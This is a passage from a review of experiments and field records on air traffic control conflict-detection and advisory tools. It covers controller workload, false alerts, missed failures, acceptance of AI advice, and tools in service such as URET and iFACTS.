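| Willems and Heiney | 16 current controllers | Three days on the tool, two on the airspace and equipment | Radar controller and associate | Some ratings higher with the full tool, none significantly lower than with paper |
| Edwards and colleagues | 8 retired controllers | A day and a half | One controller | Slightly lower in one traffic pattern, the same in the other |
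| IJtsma and colleagues | 18 students and staff | Eight practice runs | One person | No significant change |
| De Rooij, first experiment | 6 current controllers | Ten minutes | One controller | No link with the share of automated flights |

Traffic level accounts for some of the differences. Associates had to read the FAA's tool, and they had less time to do so in heavy traffic. NASA's software acted automatically, and its largest reduction in workload, 0.46 points, came in a heavy period. But in another equally heavy period, workload ratings were slightly higher with the software than without it, so traffic level cannot be the whole explanation.

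Practice probably matters more. Every group was new to its software, so the ratings include the effort of learning it. Willems and Heiney did not know how long the extra effort would last, and recommended testing people who already used such a tool every day. Inexperience could also hide a drawback, because controllers may check a new tool more carefully than they would after a year of using it.

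The results also depend on whose workload the researchers measured. In the FAA experiment, the radar controller had a higher workload than the associate in heavy traffic, at least among the six participants with complete data. The probe was on the associate's desk, so any searching it saved was for the less busy of the two.

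## Experiments in which the tool is wrong

The studies in the previous section tested whether conflict tools saved controllers effort when the tools were mostly correct. In service, a tool will sometimes be wrong. It may miss a conflict, leaving it to a controller who may have stopped looking for conflicts. Or it may give a false alert about two aircraft that would have passed safely. With the same predictions, a lower alert threshold catches more conflicts but also produces more false alerts.

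### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate predictor produces mostly false alerts when real conflicts are rare. The share of alerts that are true is:

$$S=\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

Here p is the proportion of aircraft pairs heading for a conflict, H is the hit rate (the share of those pairs that the tool flags), and F is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless pairs that it flags).

Rein and colleagues give both rates for the American conflict probe, from a test on about 11,000 encounters in recorded traffic from the Chicago centre. An encounter was any pair of aircraft that came within 30 nautical miles and 5,000 feet of each other. Because controllers had already resolved most of the real conflicts, engineers shifted the flight times to create new ones. The probe flagged 93.9 per cent of the conflicts and 12.6 per cent of the harmless encounters, but only 12 per cent of its alerts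 were true. Putting these three figures into the formula shows that about 1.8 per cent of the encounters were conflicts.

The table applies this to 1,000 encounters, 18 of which are conflicts except in the last row.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe as tested | 17 | 124 | 12% |
| Probe flags every conflict | 18 | 124 | 13% |
| Settings that screen out flights well off their routes | 18 | 52 | 25% |
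| Probe as tested, conflicts half as common | 8 | 125 | 6% |

Flagging every conflict would hardly raise the share of alerts that are true, because the false alerts come from the much larger group of aircraft pairs that are not in conflict. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 12.6 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. Excluding flights well off their assigned routes did help, probably because the software was predicting paths those aircraft were no longer flying.

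An alert counts as false even if the two aircraft pass 5.1 miles apart at the same height, though many controllers would want to watch them. In a similar test on traffic from the Washington centre, at most 10.5 per cent of the alerts were true with the settings then in use. When the engineers gave partial credit for near-conflicts, the figure was 21.5 per cent. Very few conflicts got no alert at all. Nearly all those that the engineers counted as missed did get one, but too late to meet their standard.

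According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, an alert threshold set low enough to avoid misses should make people more willing to rely on the tool when it gives no alert and less willing to act on its alerts. Most experiments on tool failure test the first half of that prediction by having the tool miss a real conflict.

### Working controllers with an imperfect aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid for detecting conflicts in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions about their routes with controllers. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without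 it.

The first result is some of the clearest evidence that a conflict tool can reduce workload for real controllers. Willems and Heiney found no reduction with their planning tool. Free flight may explain part of the difference, since aircraft that choose their own paths are harder to predict mentally and leave more work for an aid to take over. In the second result, the controllers did worse on the conflict than they would have with no aid. But this was a single conflict, and they might have done better or worse on another.

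Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied both missed conflicts and false alerts. Controllers handled a mixture of ordinary flights and free-flying aircraft for which they had no responsibility. They detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. With imperfect automation, their performance dropped significantly, and they felt more confident about working without it. An aid that missed conflicts tended to be worse than one that gave false alerts, but the difference was only marginally significant.

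Rein and colleagues calculated effect sizes from Rovira and Parasuraman's 2010 article using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. An aid that flagged two-thirds of the conflicts and never gave a false alert did not improve controllers' performance (d = 0.07). An aid that flagged every conflict, but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts, improved it moderately (d = 0.49). The aids also differed in overall accuracy, at 67 and 75 per cent, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap. The second aid gave a far smaller share of false alerts than the probe in the Chicago test, where about seven in eight alerts were false.

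False alerts did more harm than missed events in another experiment that Rein and colleagues include, in which students flew a simulated aircraft. Two aids were each right 60 per cent of the time. One flagged every real event but also 80 per cent of the harmless ones, and the students did much worse on their other tasks than with no aid (d = −2.2 and −2.4 on two measures). The other never gave a false alert but caught only a fifth of the real events, and its effects were mixed (d = −1.0 and 0.4).

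These results are compatible, because Rovira and Parasuraman measured how well controllers did the task that the aid supported, while the flight experiment measured the other tasks done alongside it. If a miss harms the handling of the conflict itself and a false alert takes time from everything else, then false alerts are probably the greater problem for workload and misses for safety. Of the 12 studies that Rein and colleagues pooled, only Rovira and Parasuraman's tested certified controllers. Rein and colleagues suspect that the other studies make imperfect aids look too good, because novices have more to gain from help and experts have more to lose from interruptions.

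### Catching a rare failure

A controller may use a tool for months before it misses anything important. Failures this rare are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and an experiment with one failure per person gets only one result from each participant. Shayne Loft and others at the University of Western Australia have dealt with this by testing large numbers of people on a simplified air traffic task.

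In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), participants worked with or without software that found and solved conflicts, and the software missed one conflict. The researchers told participants how reliable to expect the software to be. The miss came during a period when some participants expected high reliability and others expected low reliability.

The participants trusted the software more the longer they worked before it failed. They were better at catching the conflict it missed when they expected low reliability. The software reduced their workload, but they did no better on the tasks it left to them and felt more disengaged. That result matters to managers who hope a conflict tool will free controllers to do other things better, though the participants had much less reason than controllers to use spare time well.

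Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared two levels of automation. Each of the 204 student participants worked three 30-minute runs with about eight aircraft in the sector at a time. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs were real conflicts. For the other half, the software solved conflicts itself by having one aircraft climb 1,000 feet. Both versions failed on the same six of the 30 conflicts, and the student had to find and solve those by hand.

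The two groups caught about the same share of the conflicts that the software missed. But the students with higher automation, whose software solved conflicts, took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with them (d = 0.46). In that time, two airliners flying head-on would come about 3 miles closer. This group also trusted its software much more (d = 0.95). It rated its workload a little lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

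The students also rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement on ten-point scales every three minutes. When a student's workload was one point above that student's own average shortly before a failure, the odds of catching the conflict the tool had missed were lower by a factor of 1.75, which would reduce an 80 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. A one-point rise in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.4. The students therefore missed more failures when they were busier or more tired than usual, whereas many researchers expect people to miss failures because the software leaves them with too little to do.

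Griffiths and colleagues warn that such links are not yet dependable. In an earlier experiment with 102 students and the same conflict-solving software, they found no effect of workload, and students reacted more slowly to failures when their trust rose. In the new experiment, students whose trust rose were more likely to catch a missed conflict. Six failures in 90 minutes is also a lot, so the students had plenty of warning that the software made mistakes.

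Another 2025 experiment from the same university returned to a single failure. Its 192 participants used software that highlighted potential conflicts, software that solved them, or both. The table compares how often each group missed the failure.

| Software | What failed | Share of participants who missed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Solves conflicts | Solving | Baseline |
| Highlights and solves | Solving only | 8 points lower, and 23.6 seconds faster to detect it |
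| Highlights and solves | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlights conflicts | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

Participants with the least automated software did worst, although it left every decision to them. They seem to have let the highlighting direct their attention, so they paid little attention to pairs that were not highlighted. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, however, students with highlighting caught as many failures as the others and dealt with them faster. One possible reason is that they saw six failures instead of one and learned to look at the aircraft that the software had not marked. These results matter for the American probe, which also directs controllers' attention and leaves decisions to them.

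### What 18 experiments have in common

Griffiths and colleagues took their predictions from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which combined 18 experiments on automation in fields such as aviation and process control. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine does more of a task or takes over later steps, such as choosing an action.

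For each experiment, the researchers ranked both the degrees of automation and the results, treating statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the results rose consistently with the degree of automation, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
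|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance on other tasks at the same time | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |

People did better with more automation while it worked, and worse when they suddenly had to work without it. The effect on workload was weaker and just missed statistical significance. Higher automation lowered workload ratings in six experiments, raised them in two and made no consistent difference in four. Results from air traffic simulators look similarly mixed.

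The meta-analysis also found that the losses grow when automation goes from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall. A conflict probe is on the safer side of the boundary, unlike software that proposes or carries out a solution. The explanation in the meta-analysis is that people who choose their own actions understand the situation better and are more prepared to take over.

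The −0.90 should not carry much weight, though. Judging by the scores for individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both involved researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. Neither was about air traffic control. The highlighting result from Western Australia also shows that a tool can cause serious lapses without choosing any actions.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Only Metzger and Parasuraman's used experienced controllers, and the meta-analysis scored it as zero on every measure, including workload. That score is hard to reconcile with the benefits they reported for their reliable aid, unless it reflects only their second experiment or a comparison between two kinds of aid. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that experimental data can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They think simple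 and complex systems differ in kind, and would rather derive design principles by studying complex systems directly. On that view, even a consistent result with students might not apply in a control room.

### Why people miss the failures

One explanation is complacency, or too little checking. In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, trust grew over time, and participants caught more failures when they had reason to be suspicious. The overlooked pairs in the highlighting experiment fit this explanation too. But in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, students caught more failures as their trust rose, the opposite of what we would expect from complacency. They may have trusted the software more because they had learned what it tended to get wrong.

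It is also hard to say how much checking a tool warrants. A controller who still checks every pair of aircraft saves little or no effort, so the tool is meant to let controllers check less. If it misses one conflict in a thousand, a controller who checks less may be using it sensibly and will still overlook that conflict. An experiment that includes only the failure cannot show whether the controller was careless or using the tool sensibly.

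The second explanation is that people get out of the loop, losing their detailed picture of the traffic because a machine has been doing the work. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes controllers shifting from handling traffic to watching for deviations and taking over when necessary. A controller taking over would first have to work out what is happening, which fits the 12-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured. But they did not measure awareness of the traffic, so the delay might have come from misplaced trust instead. In the meta-analysis, awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two.

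Complacency and being out of the loop can happen together, but they need different solutions. A complacent controller needs a reason to look, while one who is out of the loop may look at the right aircraft and still need time to understand the situation.

The third explanation, skill loss, would take months or years to develop, so none of these experiments could test it. The students had learned the task that day and had little skill to lose. The meta-analysis mentions loss of manual skill as a drawback of automation, but bases this on performance immediately after a breakdown, which complacency or poor awareness could explain equally well. Skill loss is still a reasonable concern, but testing it would require following controllers for a long time after their centre introduced such a tool and measuring how well they worked without it.

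### Remedies

The simplest remedy with experimental support is to tell people when the tool is more likely to fail. Bowden and colleagues did this with instructions alone, and participants caught the failure more often when it came at a time of low expected reliability. A conflict probe could similarly warn controllers about climbing and descending aircraft, for which its predictions are less accurate. But the extra checking takes effort, and a warning that covered most of the traffic would remove most of the workload saving.

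Another option is to let people experience automation failures during training. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis did this, although earlier work had found that experiencing a first failure in training affects how people use automation. Rein and colleagues think that teaching controllers where the probe is strong and where it is weak could make it more useful even if its accuracy stayed low, but they did not test this with controllers.

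Designers also hope a display that clearly shows the software's state and reasoning will help people notice when it goes wrong. In the meta-analysis, the type of display made no detectable difference. With so few experiments, a real benefit could easily have been missed, so this is weak evidence against the idea.

In the 2025 experiment with 192 participants, software that highlighted conflicts as well as solving them helped as long as the highlighting kept working. When both functions failed, more people missed the conflict than with software that only solved conflicts. A warning system that uses the same trajectory predictions as the solver would often fail when the solver does, because a wrong forecast of an aircraft's path would affect both. A backup is more likely to help if it works differently, as conflict alert does when it projects an aircraft's current speed and heading without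 using the flight plan.

The meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they may have to take over. Controllers would then stay in practice and probably notice a failure sooner, but they would also keep most of the work. In the experiments where software also chose the action, routine performance improved more than average, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.51 overall.

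## Whether controllers follow the advice

Software that recommends a solution to a conflict can reduce a controller's work only if the controller accepts the recommendation without first working out a solution. A controller who rejects it has spent time reading it and still has to solve the conflict. *Cleared for Takeoff* (Schon, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited use of AI in air traffic control partly to low acceptance among its users, so designers cannot assume that recommendations will reduce controllers' work.

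### Controllers' own solutions as machine advice

Controllers may reject advice because the software solves conflicts differently from them. A program might always choose the shortest route, for example, while a controller prefers to put the two aircraft on diverging courses and stop worrying about them. Testing this idea properly would take software that solves every conflict just as a particular controller would, which nobody had managed to build. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst instead recorded controllers solving conflicts by hand and later showed them their own solutions, presented as machine advice. Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017) describes the experiment in detail.

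The sixteen participants, from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, were mostly en route controllers. Each run lasted two minutes and had one planned conflict. The researchers used only four sets of traffic, which they rotated on the screen and relabelled so that the controllers would not notice the repeats. About three weeks later, the controllers worked the same traffic with what they believed was an automated adviser. It suggested a new heading, a new speed or both for one aircraft, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject the suggestion. Half the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solutions. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own work.

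| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Average time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

Controllers clearly preferred advice that matched their own style, but they still rejected a quarter of their own solutions (64 of 256, according to Westin). The total of 256 is twice what the described procedure of eight per controller would produce, so the percentages are probably more reliable than the counts.

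These figures allow a rough estimate of how much time acceptance saves. Suppose a controller who rejects a suggestion needs 15 seconds to devise a solution, which is a guess. Advice in the controller's own style then saves an average of about 6 seconds per conflict, after subtracting the time spent answering, and advice in a colleague's style saves less than 3. If the controller needs only 10 seconds, advice in a colleague's style saves nothing. Six seconds is about an eighth of the 50 seconds that Welch and colleagues allowed for each conflict in 2007.

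The researchers assessed workload only indirectly, by asking controllers how difficult each run had been, and the answers did not depend on whose solution the controller had seen. The acceptance rates may not carry over to live traffic, because the simulator ran at four times normal speed, every aircraft stayed at the same height, and the researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict. Controllers without that assurance would presumably check the advice for longer and reject more of it.

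Heavy traffic might make controllers more likely to accept advice. They accepted 74.6 per cent of suggestions in the busier runs and 57.0 per cent in the quieter ones. Westin suspects that under time pressure they did not fully evaluate the advice. Evaluating it less thoroughly saves work but risks complacency.

### Inconsistency or distrust

Controllers might reject their own earlier solution to a conflict because people do not solve the same conflict the same way every time, or because they distrust anything that seems to come from a machine. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested both explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), with nine Swedish trainees and five experienced controllers.

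Each participant solved the same conflict, between two aircraft crossing at right angles, four times by hand. Eleven of the fourteen were consistent in whether the aircraft they moved passed behind or in front of the other. Eight always turned an aircraft in the same direction, and only six always moved the same aircraft. A recording of one solution could therefore match a controller's general style and still look wrong to them later, which may well explain many of the rejections at Shannon.

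The evidence on distrust is much weaker. The researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, which left almost no room for the label to affect acceptance. On a questionnaire, they rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. Two respondents also said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. Acceptance can therefore overstate agreement, and a controller who accepts doubtful advice may spend the next few minutes monitoring it.

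The trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions in their own style and 12 of 18 in someone else's. The difference is in the same direction as at Shannon, but two suggestions are too few to mean much.

### Advice from machine learning

The European Union's MAHALO project set out to replace the recordings with machine learning and to find out whether explaining the advice would help. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* presents the researchers' reasoning as a grid of four cases. These include "Stupid AI", which gives advice that a controller would not have chosen and cannot understand, and "Perfect AI", which gives advice that is both right and understandable.

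The main experiment, which Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, involved 34 controllers. The analysis covers 18 in Italy, with 21 years' experience on average, and 14 in Sweden, with about 17. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they supervised software that did the routine work and recommended a heading for the one conflict in each run. The recommendation came from one of three sources:

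- A personal model, meant to copy that controller.
- A group model, trained on the solutions of all the controllers.
- An optimised model, which ignored the controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with the least deviation.

The explanation also had three levels. The simplest was a line showing the new heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the fullest added text giving the intended miss distance. Controllers could accept the advice as it stood or change it first, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

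| Controllers and conflict | Advice they agreed with more | Workload ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, crossing at 68 degrees | Optimised | No significant difference |
| Italy, crossing at 134 degrees | No overall preference | Rose as advice moved away from the personal model |
| Sweden, crossing at 68 degrees | Personal and optimised | No significant difference |
| Sweden, crossing at 134 degrees | Personal and group | No significant difference |

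The only effect on workload was barely statistically significant. With four such comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result like it nearly a fifth of the time. MAHALO therefore gives little reason to think that personalised advice reduces workload. Westin and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable fits the Swedish results much better than the Italian ones. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own way of working than the personalised advice.

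MAHALO is a poor test of what good personalisation could achieve, because its personal models were weak. Six solutions per conflict were too few to train software for each controller, so the researchers built the models by hand from patterns in each controller's solutions, and most controllers' solutions varied. MAHALO does show that good personalisation is hard to get, at least from a three-hour session.

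The distance between the aircraft seems to have mattered more than the source of the advice. In Italy, the optimised model aimed to have aircraft pass about 6 to 8 nautical miles apart and gave its advice early. In Sweden, it aimed for more than 10 and gave its advice over a minute later. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the software's generally responded better to its advice. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers set their preferred margin, which would be far simpler than copying their whole style. Controllers presumably keep part of that margin to guard against prediction errors, so better trajectory prediction might make them more willing to accept smaller margins, though the experiment did not test this.

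Explanations made no significant difference to acceptance overall, though the trend was downward. When an explanation gave the intended miss distance, controllers could see at once that it was not the one they wanted. This is good for safety, since explanations should help controllers reject advice that does not suit the situation, but less good for workload, because controllers have more to read and more reasons to intervene.

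Experience may also affect whether controllers want an explanation. In interviews for *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students generally liked a "heat map" that highlighted possible conflicts. Experts preferred a version that gave one clear solution without its reasoning, and warned that the heat map could clutter the screen. The experts were hesitant about AI solutions in general because they feared losing time and control and being out of the loop. They also said that the software did not fully capture how they shared delays among several flights.

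### What people in the job say

Working controllers already check their tools selectively. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed work in two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers, though their short paper does not give the number interviewed. Controllers there learn from experience and from colleagues where a tool tends to go wrong, and in those cases they check it against other tools. They are trained never to rely on a tool alone.

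Having to check the advice limits how much work a tool can save. Checking selectively takes much less work than checking every line, but controllers need time to learn how to do it. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers use shortcuts with colleagues they know well and work more formally with newcomers. If they treat new software the same way, it will probably save them the least work in its first months.

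The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has measured some of these attitudes. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a three-week survey, ending in January 2024, in which 231 aviation professionals rated eight hypothetical situations from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. The respondents came from across aviation, including regulators, and the results do not separate out the controllers. About three-quarters worked directly with AI, so they were not a typical group.

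Two of the situations are set in control centres in 2035. In one, software finds and solves conflicts and talks to pilots while a human coordinates traffic into and out of the sector. About 61 per cent of respondents were at least a bit comfortable with this and 20 per cent were uncomfortable. In the other, a controller who has stepped in about once a year must take over in heavy traffic after a cyberattack disables the software. This situation scored lowest of the eight, with 32 per cent comfortable and 53 per cent uncomfortable.

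The two scores are not directly comparable. The cyberattack question asked whether respondents would be comfortable with their own skills, so the low score reflects concern about controllers losing their skills more than concern about the software. Those who found it unacceptable most often asked for regular manual practice. Others mentioned boredom, loss of motivation and responsibility for failures. One wrote that "skills should be used regularly in a live environment".

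Controllers' hopes are harder to find in this survey because Berlenga asked only those who rejected a situation to explain why. The clearest example is that the six Maastricht controllers in de Rooij's study were willing to give up many routine tasks.

These interviews and ratings don't measure workload. A controller may be comfortable with a tool that adds work or dislike one that removes it. Stated attitudes are better evidence of how controllers will approach a new tool, and so of how much they will check it at first.

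### Who decides and who is liable

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) rejects the idea that its members oppose all change, and its *The future of Air Traffic Management* points out that controllers face changes nearly every week. But its policy, set out in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), is that AI should only support decisions and "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (the air traffic controller). This would allow a conflict probe or a recommended heading. It seems to rule out software that solves conflicts by itself, as NASA's did in the Phoenix simulation.

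The federation also has a policy that total workload should not increase without proof that controllers and automation together can operate safely at the predicted level. It wants controllers to be able to manage their traffic safely if the tools fail, with extra training to prevent loss of skill. If an employer does not provide the training and skills decline, the federation wants traffic reduced accordingly whenever the system fails. That would remove some of the capacity the tool had added.

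IFATCA also wants controllers involved at every stage of design, from deciding whether a tool is needed to validating it. It complains that designers often bring them in only for simulator trials or final validation, after the main choices have been made. The American union made a similar complaint about the workforce plan that promotes SMART. Early involvement might well have caught the flaw in the conflict list that the FAA tested in 2002.

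Liability could make controllers too willing or too reluctant to accept advice. Under IFATCA policy, a controller is not responsible if an automated system's recommended solution leads to a loss of separation. The federation is less sure about a controller who ignores optional advice, believing it to be wrong, and then has a loss of separation, but it expects that in practice the controller would be held liable. Controllers who expect the same have a reason to accept advice they doubt and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Until the law is clear, the federation wants controllers to be free not to use an AI tool.

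## What records of tools in service show

Records from working control centres can show whether controllers still use a tool after a year and what they use it for, which a simulation lasting a few days cannot. But centres log flights, routes and delays automatically and seldom ask controllers about their workload, so most of the published evidence is about flights.

### The American conflict probe

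The conflict probe in American centres began as the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET). MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the FAA, developed URET and installed a prototype at the Indianapolis centre in January 1996 and at Memphis the following year. The trade publication AIN (2006) reported that all 20 en route centres had URET by December of that year. The FAA later built the probe into ERAM, the centres' main computer system.

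URET predicted paths from the same information as today's probe. It also compared each aircraft's radar track with its predicted path, and when the two differed by more than a set amount, it calculated a new path from the observed position, speed and rate of climb or descent. It held back alerts about unlikely conflicts because many of these conflicts disappeared when it recalculated. It looked up to 20 minutes ahead, but it gave about 12 minutes' warning on average.

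The FAA measured URET's benefit mainly in distance saved. Walker (2004) gives the FAA's counts for the ten centres that then had the tool in a MITRE review, *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites*. Controllers there changed flight plans about 41,000 times a day in June 2004, compared with 27,700 times a day in the year before each centre got URET. The FAA multiplied the extra changes by an average saving of 4.5 nautical miles per change to get 60,000 nautical miles a day, worth about $13 million a month to airlines.

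This estimate has two weaknesses. Data for the 4.5-mile figure were collected only from August 2002, after the first six centres had the tool, so nobody knows how much a change of plan saved before then. The FAA also compared a single June, a month with many thunderstorms, with the average of a whole year. Staff at the Jacksonville centre told MITRE that summer storms cause many reroutes, and each of those counts as a change even if it makes the flight longer. Season can't explain the whole increase, though, since it was 76 per cent at Indianapolis, which had used URET longest, and about 27 per cent at Denver and Fort Worth, which had only just started.

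The FAA also measured how much farther flights flew across a centre than the straight line between their entry and exit points. Between May 1999 and May 2000, this excess rose from about 5.5 to 5.8 nautical miles at Indianapolis and also rose slightly at Memphis, while the savings credited to flight plan changes grew about eightfold. Controllers may have been giving more shortcuts while weather or congestion lengthened other flights, but the recorded savings clearly did not lead directly to shorter paths.

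### Comparing flights that did and did not use URET airspace

Bolic and Hansen (2002), in *Assessing URET Benefits for Airspace Users*, used a better comparison. They measured how much flight times changed between 1999 and 2000 for flights through the Indianapolis and Memphis centres, and compared this with the change for flights elsewhere in the country. Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a new national procedure for managing delays, should then cancel out.

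They tested a July 1999 upgrade that let controllers send a new route from URET straight to the main computer. URET had already been in daily use at both centres since 1997, so the results show little about the effect of first installing a conflict probe. The table gives the extra change in minutes for flights through the two centres. Small changes in taxi time make up the rest of each total.

| Month | Total time | Departure delay | Time in the air |
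|---|---|---|---|
| February | −1.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| March | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| April | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| May | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| June | −3.3 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| July | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

July shows little effect because the upgrade was already working for most of July 1999. In the other months, most of the saving came before the aircraft left the gate. Bolic and Hansen suggest that controllers with a clearer picture of approaching traffic asked neighbouring centres less often to space flights further apart. Such requests can eventually hold flights on the ground. If Bolic and Hansen are right, the saving is indirect evidence of lower workload, since controllers ask for extra spacing partly to avoid being overloaded. But they did not examine the spacing requests.

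Weather could produce the same pattern. In June, the saving was about one minute on days with low delays nationwide and six minutes on the worst days. We would expect this if URET helped controllers route flights around storms, but also if storms happened to miss Indianapolis and Memphis more often in 2000. Bolic and Hansen report that on one stormy Sunday in February 2000, airborne times through the two centres were almost six minutes longer than on a clear Sunday a year earlier, compared with three minutes longer elsewhere. They hoped that such differences would average out over several months.

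They also checked whether the centres had become quieter. At busy times in 2000, Indianapolis handled 383 aircraft an hour, down from 397, and Memphis handled 319, down from 322. These drops are too small to explain the shorter delays, but controllers with URET were not handling more traffic either. Bolic and Hansen found little evidence that the tool enabled controllers to handle more, and attribute this partly to its place on the radar associate's desk.

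### What controllers used it for

Walker's review describes visits to the centres in 2003 and 2004. Controllers liked URET, but mostly for its electronic list of flights, which replaced the paper strips they posted, marked and reshuffled by hand. Many did not check the predicted conflicts systematically. Some found a warning 20 minutes ahead too early to be useful. Others were distracted by alerts about paths that aircraft had not yet been cleared to fly, and others took pride in finding conflicts themselves. The list also did not show which other aircraft was involved in a predicted conflict, a flaw that Willems and Heiney's controllers also met in the FAA's simulator.

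Even controllers who noticed an early warning seldom acted on it early, so the small, early turn that a probe makes possible often did not happen. The alert goes to the sector where the conflict will occur, while the aircraft may still be in the previous sector. To turn an aircraft there, a controller has to telephone a colleague who may be busier, which takes more work than waiting for the handoff and solving the conflict alone.

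Walker states that URET reduces workload but gives no measurement. The claim is plausible, since handling paper strips takes time, but that saving comes from better record-keeping and would remain without the software's predictions. Controllers also used to learn of route changes from new paper strips. URET updated routes without alerting them, so they sometimes planned around the old route and noticed too late.

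The best sign that URET reduced the team's work is that sectors more often had only one controller after it arrived, which MITRE had not expected. Presumably supervisors decided that one person could cope. Walker relies on observations and local reports, however, and does not count the hours that sectors were staffed this way. Traffic also fell after the attacks of September 2001, just before the FAA introduced the production version. The remaining controller may not have had an easier time, having to watch the radar while also operating URET's separate screen, keyboard and trackball. Controllers working alone used the conflict predictions less.

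MITRE's analysts also examined 37 cases at Indianapolis and Memphis in which controllers had let aircraft get too close. Where the data were reliable, URET gave an average of seven minutes' warning, compared with about two from conflict alert. Both centres already had the URET prototype, so an earlier warning was not enough to prevent these errors.

### False alerts in working control rooms

Controllers who hear many false alarms may respond late to a real one, or not at all. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for this effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts from five American facilities in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). They classified each alert as true or false, then checked whether an aircraft changed its path, how soon, and whether the two aircraft came too close.

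About 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond more slowly or less often to true ones, and these facilities did not have more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

This is reassuring, particularly because the controllers were handling real traffic. But five facilities are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If controllers had often already found the conflict, false alerts had little opportunity to slow them down. Controllers who depended on the alert, perhaps because a tool was searching for conflicts for them, might react differently. Wickens and colleagues also did not measure how much attention the false alerts took.

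Other field studies give higher figures for useless alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated from the length of alerts and the timing of controllers' responses that 62 per cent of en route conflict alerts were a nuisance, as were 44 per cent of those near airports. The studies classified alerts differently, which may account for much of the gap, since an alert about a conflict the controller is already solving can be a nuisance without being false. Experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months at one West African upper-airspace centre to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). That is less than one alert a day, so these alerts take up hardly any time, but they could lead controllers to disbelieve a real one.

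### Britain's iFACTS

The nearest British equivalent is iFACTS. NATS, which runs the country's en route control, introduced it at its Swanwick centre in 2011. FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts* had reported a planned start in the winter of 2008–9. According to NATS's *Automation and ATC* (2015), the software predicts each aircraft's path up to 18 minutes ahead, using radar, weather data, a model of aircraft behaviour and what the controller has typed in. Before clearing an aircraft to a new height, the controller can call up a graphic showing any conflicts the change would cause. The software also warns the controller if an aircraft departs from its clearance.

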